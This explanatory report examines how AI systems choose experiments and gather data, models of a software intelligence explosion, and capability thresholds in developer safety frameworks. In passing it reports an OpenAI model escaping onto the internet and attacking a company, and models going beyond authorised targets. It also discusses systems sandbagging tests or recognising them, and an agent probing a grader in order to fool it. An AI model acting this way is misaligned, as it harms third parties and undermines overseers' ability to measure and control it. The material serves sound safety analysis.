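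One reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a more basic objection. A researcher's taste goes out of date as a field moves on, and keeping it current means learning from a few recent results. If AI needs far more examples than people do, a rapid rise in capability might be difficult or impossible until its learning improves. Forethought's report suggests that AI could make up for such weaknesses with constant testing and a great deal of computation. The agents in the shadow evaluations could have run more tests, but they gave up on promising ideas after weak experiments. This evidence favours the reader's view for the models of mid-2026.

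### Waiting for the physical world

Both sides in Transformer's account mostly agree that experiments outside a computer will delay even a very capable AI. Cells have to grow, reactions have to finish, and patients have to recover or fall ill.

Extra equipment can sometimes make up for slow experiments. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest dose of a drug that stops a bacterium growing, to within 1/9,000 of the possible range. Each test takes a night and gives a clear answer. Running one test a night, the biologist can halve the range each time and finish in 14 nights. A robot that tests 96 doses at once divides the range into 97 parts each night, so it needs only two nights (97 × 97 is 9,409), though it uses 192 tests instead of 14. Choosing the doses faster would save no time, since the biologist can already do that during the day.

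Autonomous laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, are attractive mainly because they can run many tests in each round and start the next round as soon as the results arrive. But the equipment has to measure the right thing. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a camera that mistakes a reflection or the edge of some foam for the surface of a liquid. The system could check by looking from another angle or weighing the container, but only if it recognised that the first reading was doubtful. It would also need to record details such as which batch of a chemical it used, or it could mistake the effect of a bad batch for a discovery.

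More equipment doesn't help when a single experiment takes years. Transformer notes that AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Enrolling more people in the trial would make the answer more precise but wouldn't produce it sooner. A blood test that predicted lifespan could shorten the trial, but researchers would first have to show that a medicine which improves the test result also lengthens life. Choosing the right experiment is especially valuable here because a poor choice could waste decades, but even a well-chosen experiment would still take years.

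A robot's attempt at a task may take only seconds, but somebody often has to prepare the next one. According to *Physical AI*, Mirchandani and colleagues found in 2025 that the main work in letting robots collect their own data includes setting up the workspace, putting objects back, detecting success and keeping conditions stable. On some tasks, a few human demonstrations helped more than many attempts by the robot alone.

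DROID, a public collection of robot recordings, contains 76,000 recordings totalling 350 hours, or about 17 seconds each. If an attempt takes 17 seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to put the objects back, the robot works for only 36 per cent of the time. A robot that chose its attempts better would need fewer of them, and so fewer resets, but choosing faster would save little time.

Detecting success accurately matters most when success is rare. Suppose a robot succeeds at 5 per cent of its attempts, and the program that checks the result is wrong one time in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts, the program will accept 45 successes and 95 failures. Only about a third of the accepted attempts will be successes, and collecting more data this way won't change that proportion.

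In some systems, AI and people share the work of collecting data. In AutoRT, one model describes the scene and another proposes tasks, which existing robot software or human operators then carry out. Robots can also play with objects without a fixed goal, which produces slips and failures that demonstrations rarely show. Simulations can produce many more of these failures at no risk to the robot, but somebody still has to check the simulations against reality. None of these methods has enabled robots to learn nearly as efficiently as people. Patel says that people can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't enabled AI to do complex, open-ended work with one.

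Even a fast experiment may have to wait if mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours because it could lose any number of games without harm. Self-driving cars have taken decades. Narayanan and Kapoor, cited by Transformer, attribute this to safety and practical limits on how quickly each version can learn.

### Where choosing data matters most

Choosing data is likely to be the limiting step where reliable results take little time and money to get. In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check an answer in seconds, so the harder task is finding problems that will teach the model something. Most of the agents' problems in AutoDataBench were too easy or too hard. In pretraining, developers already have a huge amount of text and get large gains from selecting the right parts. AI research as a whole is closer to these areas than most sciences are, although its larger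 experiments also need scarce computing power.

Obtaining data is the limiting step for robots, for work that leaves no record of how people did it, and for anything that depends on slow changes in bodies or markets. Even a system that chose perfectly which data to collect would have to wait for objects to be put back, firms to share their records or patients to age. Sceptics therefore have good reason to expect long delays in these fields, even after AI has automated AI research.

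Much of chemistry and biology lies in between. If an assay takes a night and a robot can run thousands at once, choosing experiments well matters most when only a few would be informative. If nearly any experiment would be useful, buying more robots may work just as well. As AI gets better at choosing, a larger share of research time will go to running experiments, and obtaining data will become the bottleneck in more of these fields.

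## How the choice of experiments enters models of AI progress

An AI system that chooses better experiments speeds up AI research, which leads to systems that choose better still. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model in which this loop alone could drive a software intelligence explosion (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The model is unusual in counting research taste separately from the number of experiments.

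### Taste times throughput

Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarised the equations after talking to the forecasters. Research effort R is

R = T × X

where X is throughput and T is taste, meaning how much researchers get out of each experiment. The model sets T at 1 for the median human researcher and at 3.7 for one at the 99.9th percentile. Ten experiments of the second researcher's choosing are therefore worth as much as 37 of the first's.

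Research effort raises software efficiency S, a measure of how far the developer's methods stretch a given amount of computing power. In suitable units, S grows at the rate

g = R/S^β

The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 1, research effort has to double each time S doubles to keep growth steady.

More capable AI systems have better taste, which completes the feedback loop. The model measures their capability by *effective compute*, E = C × S, where C is the computing power used for training. If taste, T, doubles m times whenever E doubles, then T is proportional to E^m.

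Now suppose throughput and hardware stay fixed. Taste then grows in proportion to S^m, and the growth rate is proportional to

S^(m − β)

Growth speeds up only if m is greater than β.

Suppose β = 1, so that each doubling of S makes further progress twice as hard, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If m is 0.5, each doubling raises taste by a factor of 1.41, and the next three take 17, 24 and 34 months. If m is 1.2, each doubling raises taste by a factor of 2.3, and the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. If this second pattern continued, any number of doublings would take less than eight years in total. S cannot double forever, so the full model also includes limits that eventually slow growth.

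The forecasters don't know m or β precisely, so they ran many simulations with different values. Taste alone sped up growth in 38 per cent of the simulations that used the parameter ranges of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. In the median case, each doubling of taste took 20 per cent longer than the one before, so β was about a quarter larger than m.

That 38 per cent excludes the effects of hardware growth and automated coding, so it is not the chance of rapid progress overall. After allowing for factors the model omits, Lifland forecast a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of AI taking over all coding.

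Small changes to the inputs have large effects near the threshold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the model in August 2026. Lifland raised the ratio between top and median human taste from 3.7 to 4, and the rate at which AI taste moves up the human scale from 2.1 to 2.3. Together these changes raise m by about 16 per cent. If β stayed the same, each doubling of taste in the median case would take only about 7 per cent longer than the last. The revised model also simulates the training of new AI systems, which slows progress somewhat because a better method helps only once the developer has trained a system with it.

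### Picking the best of a hundred

How far taste could rise above the human range depends on how much experiments differ in value. Suppose a researcher has 100 candidate experiments, can run only one, and knows in advance which is most valuable. Let the average candidate be worth 1.

If the values follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a candidate is worth more than x is e^(−x). The best of n candidates is then worth, on average,

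1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is 5.2 for 100 candidates. Under a *Pareto* law with exponent 2, great experiments are less rare, because the chance of exceeding x falls only as 1/x². An experiment twice as valuable is four times as rare. The best of n is then worth about √(πn)/2, or 8.9 for 100 candidates.

| Candidates | Values spread evenly from 0 to 2 | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
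| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 88.6 |

If values are spread evenly, a researcher who considers 100 candidates gains almost nothing by considering more. If they follow an exponential distribution, every tenfold increase in candidates adds about 2.3 to the value of the best one. Under the Pareto law, every fourfold increase doubles that value.

Data on human researchers can't easily show which law is right. To do 3.7 times as well as a random choice, a researcher with perfect foresight needs about 22 candidates if values are exponential and about 17 under the Pareto law. The two laws give very different predictions only far outside the human range. Kwa wondered whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would really have ideas 50 times as good, as the model's formula implies. Finding an experiment worth 50 times the average would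 take about 3,200 candidates under the Pareto law, but about 3 × 10²¹ if values are exponential.

All of this assumes that the researcher can recognise the best experiment before running it. Suppose the researcher can identify the ten best candidates but can't rank them, and picks one at random. The expected value falls to 3.3 if values are exponential and 3.1 if they follow the Pareto law. The Pareto law's advantage disappears because it came from telling the best experiment apart from others that were very good.

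Small trial runs could help the researcher rank the 100 candidate experiments, but they also use computing power. If each trial uses a hundredth as much as a full experiment, testing all the candidates uses as much as one full experiment. This halves the return on computing power, to 4.4 under the Pareto law, even if the trials predict the full results perfectly.

The same calculation gives a rough value for m if the number of candidates that an AI system can properly assess doubles whenever effective compute doubles. Under the Pareto law, the value of the best candidate grows as the square root of that number, so m is 0.5. With exponential values, m shrinks towards zero as the number of candidates rises. An m of 1.2 would therefore also require something else, such as systems that think of better candidates. An m of 0.5 would be enough to make growth accelerate if β were 0.3, but not if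 β were 1.

### What researchers expect from better choices

The best available opinions come from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), based on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined a company with 30 digital copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

Two of the five researchers expected better experiment design to speed up the experimental part of a project by about 10 to 15 per cent. Two others expected that part to go at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast. The fifth estimated that eliminating every bug would give a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times, and expected a smaller gain from better experiment design.

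Their reasons match the two ends of the table. One thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, of which the Pareto law is an example, so a company with more thinking time could run more of the exceptional ones. Another thought that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. One researcher guessed, however, that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies already manage to run despite their internal inefficiencies. If so, better selection would add little even if experiments were very unequal in value.

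Five people from the interviewers' own networks are a small and probably biased sample. The scenario also assumed the copies had the same skills as the employees they replaced, so the estimates cover the benefit of thinking longer about each experiment and may be too low for a system with better research taste than any person.

### When computing power limits experiments

Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. They guessed that overall progress in the scenario might be 2 to 20 times as fast, despite 900 times as much thinking.

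In the AI Futures Model, the rate at which experiments are run depends on both coding work and computing power. Neither can fully replace the other, so additional automated coding helps less and less as experiments wait for computing power. The forecasters are very unsure how much faster research would go with unlimited coding, and their 90 per cent interval runs from 2 to 201 times.

When throughput has a ceiling, taste matters more, because choosing better experiments is the main way left to speed up research. This is why the forecasters expect taste to drive any software intelligence explosion. But the ceiling also makes the feedback loop fragile. When β is 1 and m is 1.2, growth speeds up by only 15 per cent with each doubling of software efficiency. If a useful experiment needed 15 per cent more computing power after each doubling, throughput would fall enough to cancel the acceleration.

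That could happen if new methods have to be tested on large models. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that some techniques fail at small scale but work at large scale. Training on human feedback, for example, may not improve GPT-2 even though it improves GPT-4. A researcher who screened ideas on small models would reject some of the best ones. Other interviewees expected large savings from working out which questions a small experiment can answer, and one estimated that this would give a tenfold speed-up.

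Epoch AI's call for experiments on this dispute includes a rough estimate of the effect of keeping hardware fixed. The estimate uses *returns to research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double. In the model from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, progress accelerates only if this number is above 1.

Epoch estimated that software efficiency grows by 1.1 a year on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, inputs grow by 1.15 a year, so the returns (efficiency growth divided by input growth) are about 0.96. If computing power stops growing, only the one-third weight on staff still counts, and the returns fall to about 0.32.

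This is a serious objection to an explosion driven by adding researchers. It is weaker against one driven by taste, because Epoch's calculation doesn't allow each unit of computing power to become more productive as the choice of experiments improves. The AI Futures forecasters criticise Forethought's model on similar grounds, because it converts every improvement in AI into a number of extra workers. Epoch suggests randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover. That would show how far a lack of computing power limits discovery, and whether some researchers discover much more than others with the same budget.

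### Taste needs experience

In the AI Futures Model, AI systems' research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, depends only on effective compute, so it never goes out of date as a field moves on. One reader replied to the forecasters that AI systems can acquire taste from old textbooks and interviews with experts, but need new experiments to keep it current.

If each doubling of software efficiency made 13 per cent of existing taste obsolete, that loss would cancel the acceleration in the example where m is 1.2. But automated coding lets researchers run more experiments, which could develop their taste faster than it does in the model.

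The evidence behind m is thin. In 2025 the forecasters based their estimate of how quickly AI taste improves on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. They also asked people how much more valuable better researchers' experiments are. From the 12 responses, they found that taste rises by about the same factor per standard deviation across the upper half of the human range. They advised taking this result with "a huge grain of salt", and it doesn't show whether the pattern continues beyond the best human.

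By August 2026, there was more direct evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from a then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, which tested AI systems on research-taste tasks with checkable answers and found that Anthropic's Opus 5 performed as well as human experts. Current agents do best at research with checkable answers, so parity there doesn't imply parity in open-ended work.

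### Forecasts without taste

A forecast of rapid progress doesn't need a theory of taste. Kwa wrote a simpler model to check this, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and treats taste as part of ordinary research work. The growth rate of software efficiency is

g = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

where L is human labour, f is the share of tasks that AI can do, C is computing power, and α and ζ measure the returns to labour and computing power. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks. At 99 per cent automation they put 100 times as much labour into each. But if α is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, this raises the growth rate only 2.5 times.

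The median simulation still reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Much of this comes from computing power, which the model assumes grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Kwa's result therefore suggests that AI could transform research even if its taste never became superhuman. It can't show whether better taste would start an explosion on fixed hardware, because the model has no mechanism for one.

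Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also avoid modelling taste, but they give a threshold that researchers could check against data. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They estimate returns to research of about 1, so a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort to keep growth steady, which means raising research productivity by roughly 15 per cent per point. A larger increase per point would produce self-sustaining acceleration.

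They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. An average of 15 per cent would have required a more than ninefold gain.

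Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true average even further below the threshold. But an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise, and they think the gain per point is increasing. The figure also combines all the ways AI helps. They mention a lack of taste as one reason research might keep needing people, and leave modelling it to future work.

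### The acceleration of 2026

Evidence of a much larger effect appeared two months later. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR found the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on an internal index since October 2025, up from about 15 before. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

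METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public report leaves out the supporting evidence.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect an AI system that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

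Taste plays a large part in the new forecast, but Lifland and colleagues partly inferred the AI systems' level of taste from the 1.7-fold speed-up. One of their methods keeps only the simulations that match that speed-up. In the median remaining simulation, AI systems had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This is a reasonable way to update a model, but the result isn't independent evidence that better taste caused the speed-up.

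In these equations, the same data are consistent with very different increases in research effort. Suppose software efficiency rose fivefold in a year, the rate Kwa assumed for January 2026. For growth to be 1.9 times as fast at the end of the year as at the start, research effort must have risen about threefold if β is 0.3 and more than ninefold if β is 1. Better taste, higher throughput or both could have produced either increase. There are good reasons to think throughput rose a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold increase in the code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also note OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

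Measurements of AI *time horizons* have the same ambiguity. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR also reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Longer horizons could let agents run more experiments without help, but a model can complete a long software task without having to decide which question is worth studying.

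The December 2026 account by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, bears more directly on the S in the equations. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with less computing power than outsiders supposed. This supports the idea that software can improve quickly without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the account doesn't distinguish the effect of choosing experiments well from the effect of running many.

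Cunningham and colleagues cite the most direct measurement so far, Anthropic's comparison of AI and human decisions in AI research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. This is evidence that taste is improving, but a win rate doesn't give the value of T. A system that gained 0.2 on each of 64 decisions and lost 0.4 on each of the other 36 would do slightly worse overall than the people it usually beat. If a few experiments matter far more than the rest, the decisions about those few could outweigh all the others.

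Kwa thinks researchers could already test taste properly. One way would be to give AI systems and people the same list of proposed experiments and the same computing budget, run every experiment that either side picks, and compare the value of the results. The trial would have to be large, because one lucky pick could decide a small one. Under the Pareto law, the best of 20 randomly chosen experiments accounts for about a fifth of their total value on average.

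## Whether self-directed data collection can serve as a capability threshold

Forecasters can work with a rough estimate of how well AI systems choose experiments, but a developer deciding whether to tighten security or pause training needs a specific threshold and a way to tell when a model has crossed it.

### What makes a threshold useful

Two assessors who look at the same evidence should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. They should be able to run the test before the model does any harm. Crossing the threshold should mean that serious harm has become more likely, and it should happen early enough for the developer to add safeguards.

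It can be hard to agree on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. After an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company in July 2026, experts still couldn't say whether it had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argues that if this incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

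The faster an ability improves, the further below the dangerous level the threshold has to be. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, testing takes one month and building safeguards takes six. The threshold then has to be 1.75 doublings below the dangerous level, or about 3.4 times lower, to leave those seven months. If the doubling time falls to two months, the threshold has to be 3.5 doublings below, or about 11 times lower.

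### What current frameworks measure

The closest thresholds in current safety frameworks concern automated AI research. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives two ways to meet its threshold. The first is that models can replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without much help from AI. This second route also requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend looks likely to speed up further.

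Anthropic counts progress in multiples. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is a factor of 9. Twice that rate would be a factor of 9², or 81, in a year. A factor of 76 would be 1.97 times the normal rate, just short of double.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts several months. The speed criterion gives little warning. If "several months" means three, AI will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before OpenAI can confirm that the criterion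 is met.

The superhuman agent could give earlier warning, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI hasn't defined it. The critique also notes that no outside group evaluated GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although outside groups did test its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI decided in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High and that GPT-6.2 Sol had not. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list tests for Critical ability in biology and cybersecurity, but only tests for High in self-improvement. The definitions may also change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

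The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists adaptive learning of new tasks and automated AI research among the capabilities developers should consider, but leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published to explain how the company's practices fit the code and other laws, has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

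None of these thresholds for AI research mentions data acquisition or the choice of experiments. The EU's "adaptive learning" comes close, but a system can adapt quickly to examples that people chose for it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology comes closer in practice, because it includes a model that, once connected to equipment, could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Such a model would probably have to choose some of its own experiments, but the threshold concerns what it could make, regardless of how it chose them.

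### Anthropic's decision in November 2026

Anthropic announced in an investor filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with two earlier versions. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

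The observed evidence was very close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the report's private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR's own estimate of the acceleration was too uncertain to settle the question.

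Acting on expectations gives a developer more time, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner notes that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models.

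The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less strict. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy lists security research, logging and alignment tests that Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its competitors do. It also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

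### Counting experiments

A test of self-directed data collection could avoid some of these problems, because assessors could run it on a single model before anybody used that model for research. One candidate is the ratio

Q = N_expert / N_system

where each N is the number of experiments needed to reach the same result. A Q of 2 means that the system needs half as many as the expert.

The problems should be unfamiliar to the system but close enough to an existing field that experts exist, such as a simulated chemistry with altered laws. They should come without a list of possible explanations. The required result should be one a program can check, such as predicting the outcomes of 100 new experiments to within 5 per cent, so that a system can succeed even if it describes its theory differently from the expert. A system that never reaches that result scores zero.

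The figures in this table are invented.

| Domain | Expert's experiments | System's experiments | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated chemistry | 60 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Strength of a new alloy | 40 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Faults in AI training runs | 24 | 60 | 0.4 |

If the pass mark is 1, the system passes in chemistry and fails in the other two domains. The ordinary average of the three ratios is 1.4, which looks like a pass. But the average of the inverted ratios is 1.36, which would mean the system needs 36 per cent more experiments than the expert. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three ratios' product, avoids this contradiction and gives 0.99. But an assessor worried about rapid AI progress should look mainly at the training runs, where the system does badly.

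The test would also be expensive. Suppose the number of experiments typically varies by a factor of two, both between experts and between runs of the system. With ten experts and ten runs, a measured Q of 1.5 would be consistent with a true value from about 0.8 to 2.8. To estimate Q to within about 25 per cent, assessors would need around 75 experts and 75 runs in each domain.

Q combines exploration quality with modelling efficiency. Kuroki and colleagues separated the two using a list of mechanisms, which this test deliberately omits. Combining them is acceptable for a threshold, since a system that learns twice as much from each experiment may be as worrying as one that chooses its experiments twice as well.

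Leaving out throughput is a bigger problem. A system with a Q of 0.5 that runs ten times as many experiments a week still gets the result five times as fast. A cheap simulation also counts the same as a million-dollar training run, so assessors might have to weight experiments by cost.

Neither a low nor a high score is conclusive. A system could lower its Q on purpose by running experiments it didn't need. OpenAI calls deliberate underperformance *sandbagging* and studies it as a possible risk. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. A developer could raise Q by training a model on similar problems, as ARC Prize suspects happened with its earlier benchmarks. Assessors would therefore need new domains for each round of testing.

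### Two crossings that have already happened

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions as the human baseline in the closed games of ARC-AGI-3, so its Q there was about 2. The acceleration at Anthropic had begun 11 months earlier, in October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026), and OpenAI's own pretraining had begun to improve faster early in 2026. Astra's success may have resulted from faster progress, but it can't have started it. It is hard to tell whether Astra has since added to the pace, because METR finished studying Anthropic only a month after Astra's result.

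Crossing the threshold also didn't bring an obvious increase in dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond an authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test itself, and the test measures what a model tends to do, not how much harm its skills would allow.

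The agents in Athanor passed a different threshold when they trained a small model to match its developer's own version. Their Q is unknown because nobody has published how many experiments the developer's staff needed. It could be low, since the agents explored few of the available datasets. An assessor would conclude from the finished model that the agents had matched human experts, but might not conclude this from their choice of experiments.

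Athanor can't have changed the pace of frontier progress directly, because it produced a small model about as good as one from 2025. Doing the same for the most capable models, with no stronger model to learn from, might have a much larger effect.

Neither case is a fair trial of the proposed test, because the games had clear goals and immediate feedback, and Athanor had no count of human experiments for comparison. Both cases do show that a developer shouldn't treat parity on one convenient task as a sign that rapid progress is about to begin.

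### A step or a slope

A threshold works best if ability rises gradually enough for assessors to notice a system approaching it, but there are good reasons to expect a sudden rise. An investigation has many stages, and a mistake at any of them can ruin it. If there are ten stages and a system gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it completes 11 per cent of its investigations. At 95 per cent it completes 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent it completes 90 per cent. Adding a missing component can also raise ability suddenly, as when OpenAI's memory tools greatly improved Astra's play without any change to the model.

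Yet a jump in a score doesn't always mean a jump in ability. ARC Prize cuts systems off at five times the human number of actions. A system that improved steadily from needing ten times as many actions as a human to needing twice as many would therefore score nothing at first and then appear to improve suddenly, although its Q had risen smoothly from 0.1 to 0.5.

Evidence from AI research also looks more like gradual change than a threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026 to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. That suggests AI's contribution grew over the year. Agents that post-train small models also improved over several months.

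A gradual rise in ability could still produce a sudden change in the pace of progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) emphasises that its argument needs only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, not discontinuous jumps. Growth begins to accelerate once the gains from better choices outweigh the rising difficulty of progress.

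A steep rise can look like a sudden jump if tests are too infrequent. If Q rose from 0.5 to 2 over six months, a developer that tested only at the start and end would see a clear failure followed by a clear pass. Monthly tests would show Q near 1 after three months, though with only a few runs per test, noise could hide the month-to-month rise.

### What it would add to a threshold on automated research

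The case against a separate threshold is that data collection matters for an intelligence explosion only if it speeds up AI research, and existing thresholds already cover that speedup. Forethought's definition of full automation includes formulating research questions and designing experiments, so a system couldn't meet it without choosing its own data. AI could also accelerate research by increasing throughput alone, which a threshold on Q would miss. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes it harder to argue that data collection is the one missing ability.

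But a threshold on overall progress comes late. The company has to measure a trend across several models or, like Anthropic, rely on forecasts that outsiders can't check. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Q on AI research problems could be one, if assessors can make the test reliable enough.

A threshold based on self-directed data collection could be more useful outside AI research. Anthropic's threshold covers automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company currently evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. A system might become very good at choosing laboratory experiments without making AI progress faster. A test of Q in chemistry or materials science could detect that skill, while a measure of the overall pace of AI progress would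 not.

Self-directed data collection would probably not yet qualify as one of OpenAI's tracked categories. These require tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm, and nobody has shown that Q does. Self-directed data collection would fit better among the abilities that OpenAI studies because they need better measurement or could weaken existing safeguards.

Developers could test models they already have to find out whether it deserves more than that. If Q on AI research problems rose several months before progress sped up at Anthropic and OpenAI, it would have given useful warning. If Q rose only afterwards, developers would do better to keep the threshold on automated research as a whole and use Q to help explain why progress had sped up.

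## What an agent's choice of experiments reveals about its aims

Q measures how well an agent chooses experiments, but not what it is trying to find out or why. The agent's choices give some evidence of this. Gathering information usually takes time or money, so an agent normally has reason to do it only when the result could change a decision that matters to its aims.

The biologist with 20 possible mechanisms would start by splitting the list in half if the aim was just to identify the mechanism, but might first test for the one that would poison human cells if the aim was to decide on clinical trials. A colleague who saw only that the biologist had ordered this test could therefore make a reasonable guess at the aim. The colleague could also infer that the biologist wasn't already sure the compound spared human cells, because otherwise there would be nothing to gain from the test.

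### From a choice to a goal

Bayes' rule makes this guess precise. If an agent chooses design d, the probability that it has goal g is

P(g | d) = P(d | g) P(g) / Σ P(d | g′) P(g′)

where P(g) is the observer's prior and the sum covers every goal the observer considers. The hard part is P(d | g), the chance that an agent with goal g would choose that design. An ideal agent would always choose the most valuable one, but real agents make mistakes. A common assumption is that the chance rises exponentially with the design's value, V:

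P(d | g) = e^(βV(d, g)) / Σ e^(βV(d′, g))

The sum covers every design the agent could have chosen, and β measures how reliably it picks the better ones. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random, so its choices give no evidence about its aims.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to choose training data that will raise a small model's score on an exam graded by a program. At each step the agent can either vary the training data or submit blank answers to see how the grader responds. If its goal is to do the task, varying the data is worth 0.8 and submitting blank answers is worth 0.1. If its goal is to learn how the grader works, perhaps in order to fool it, these values are reversed. Let β be 3, and suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent's goal is to learn how the grader works.

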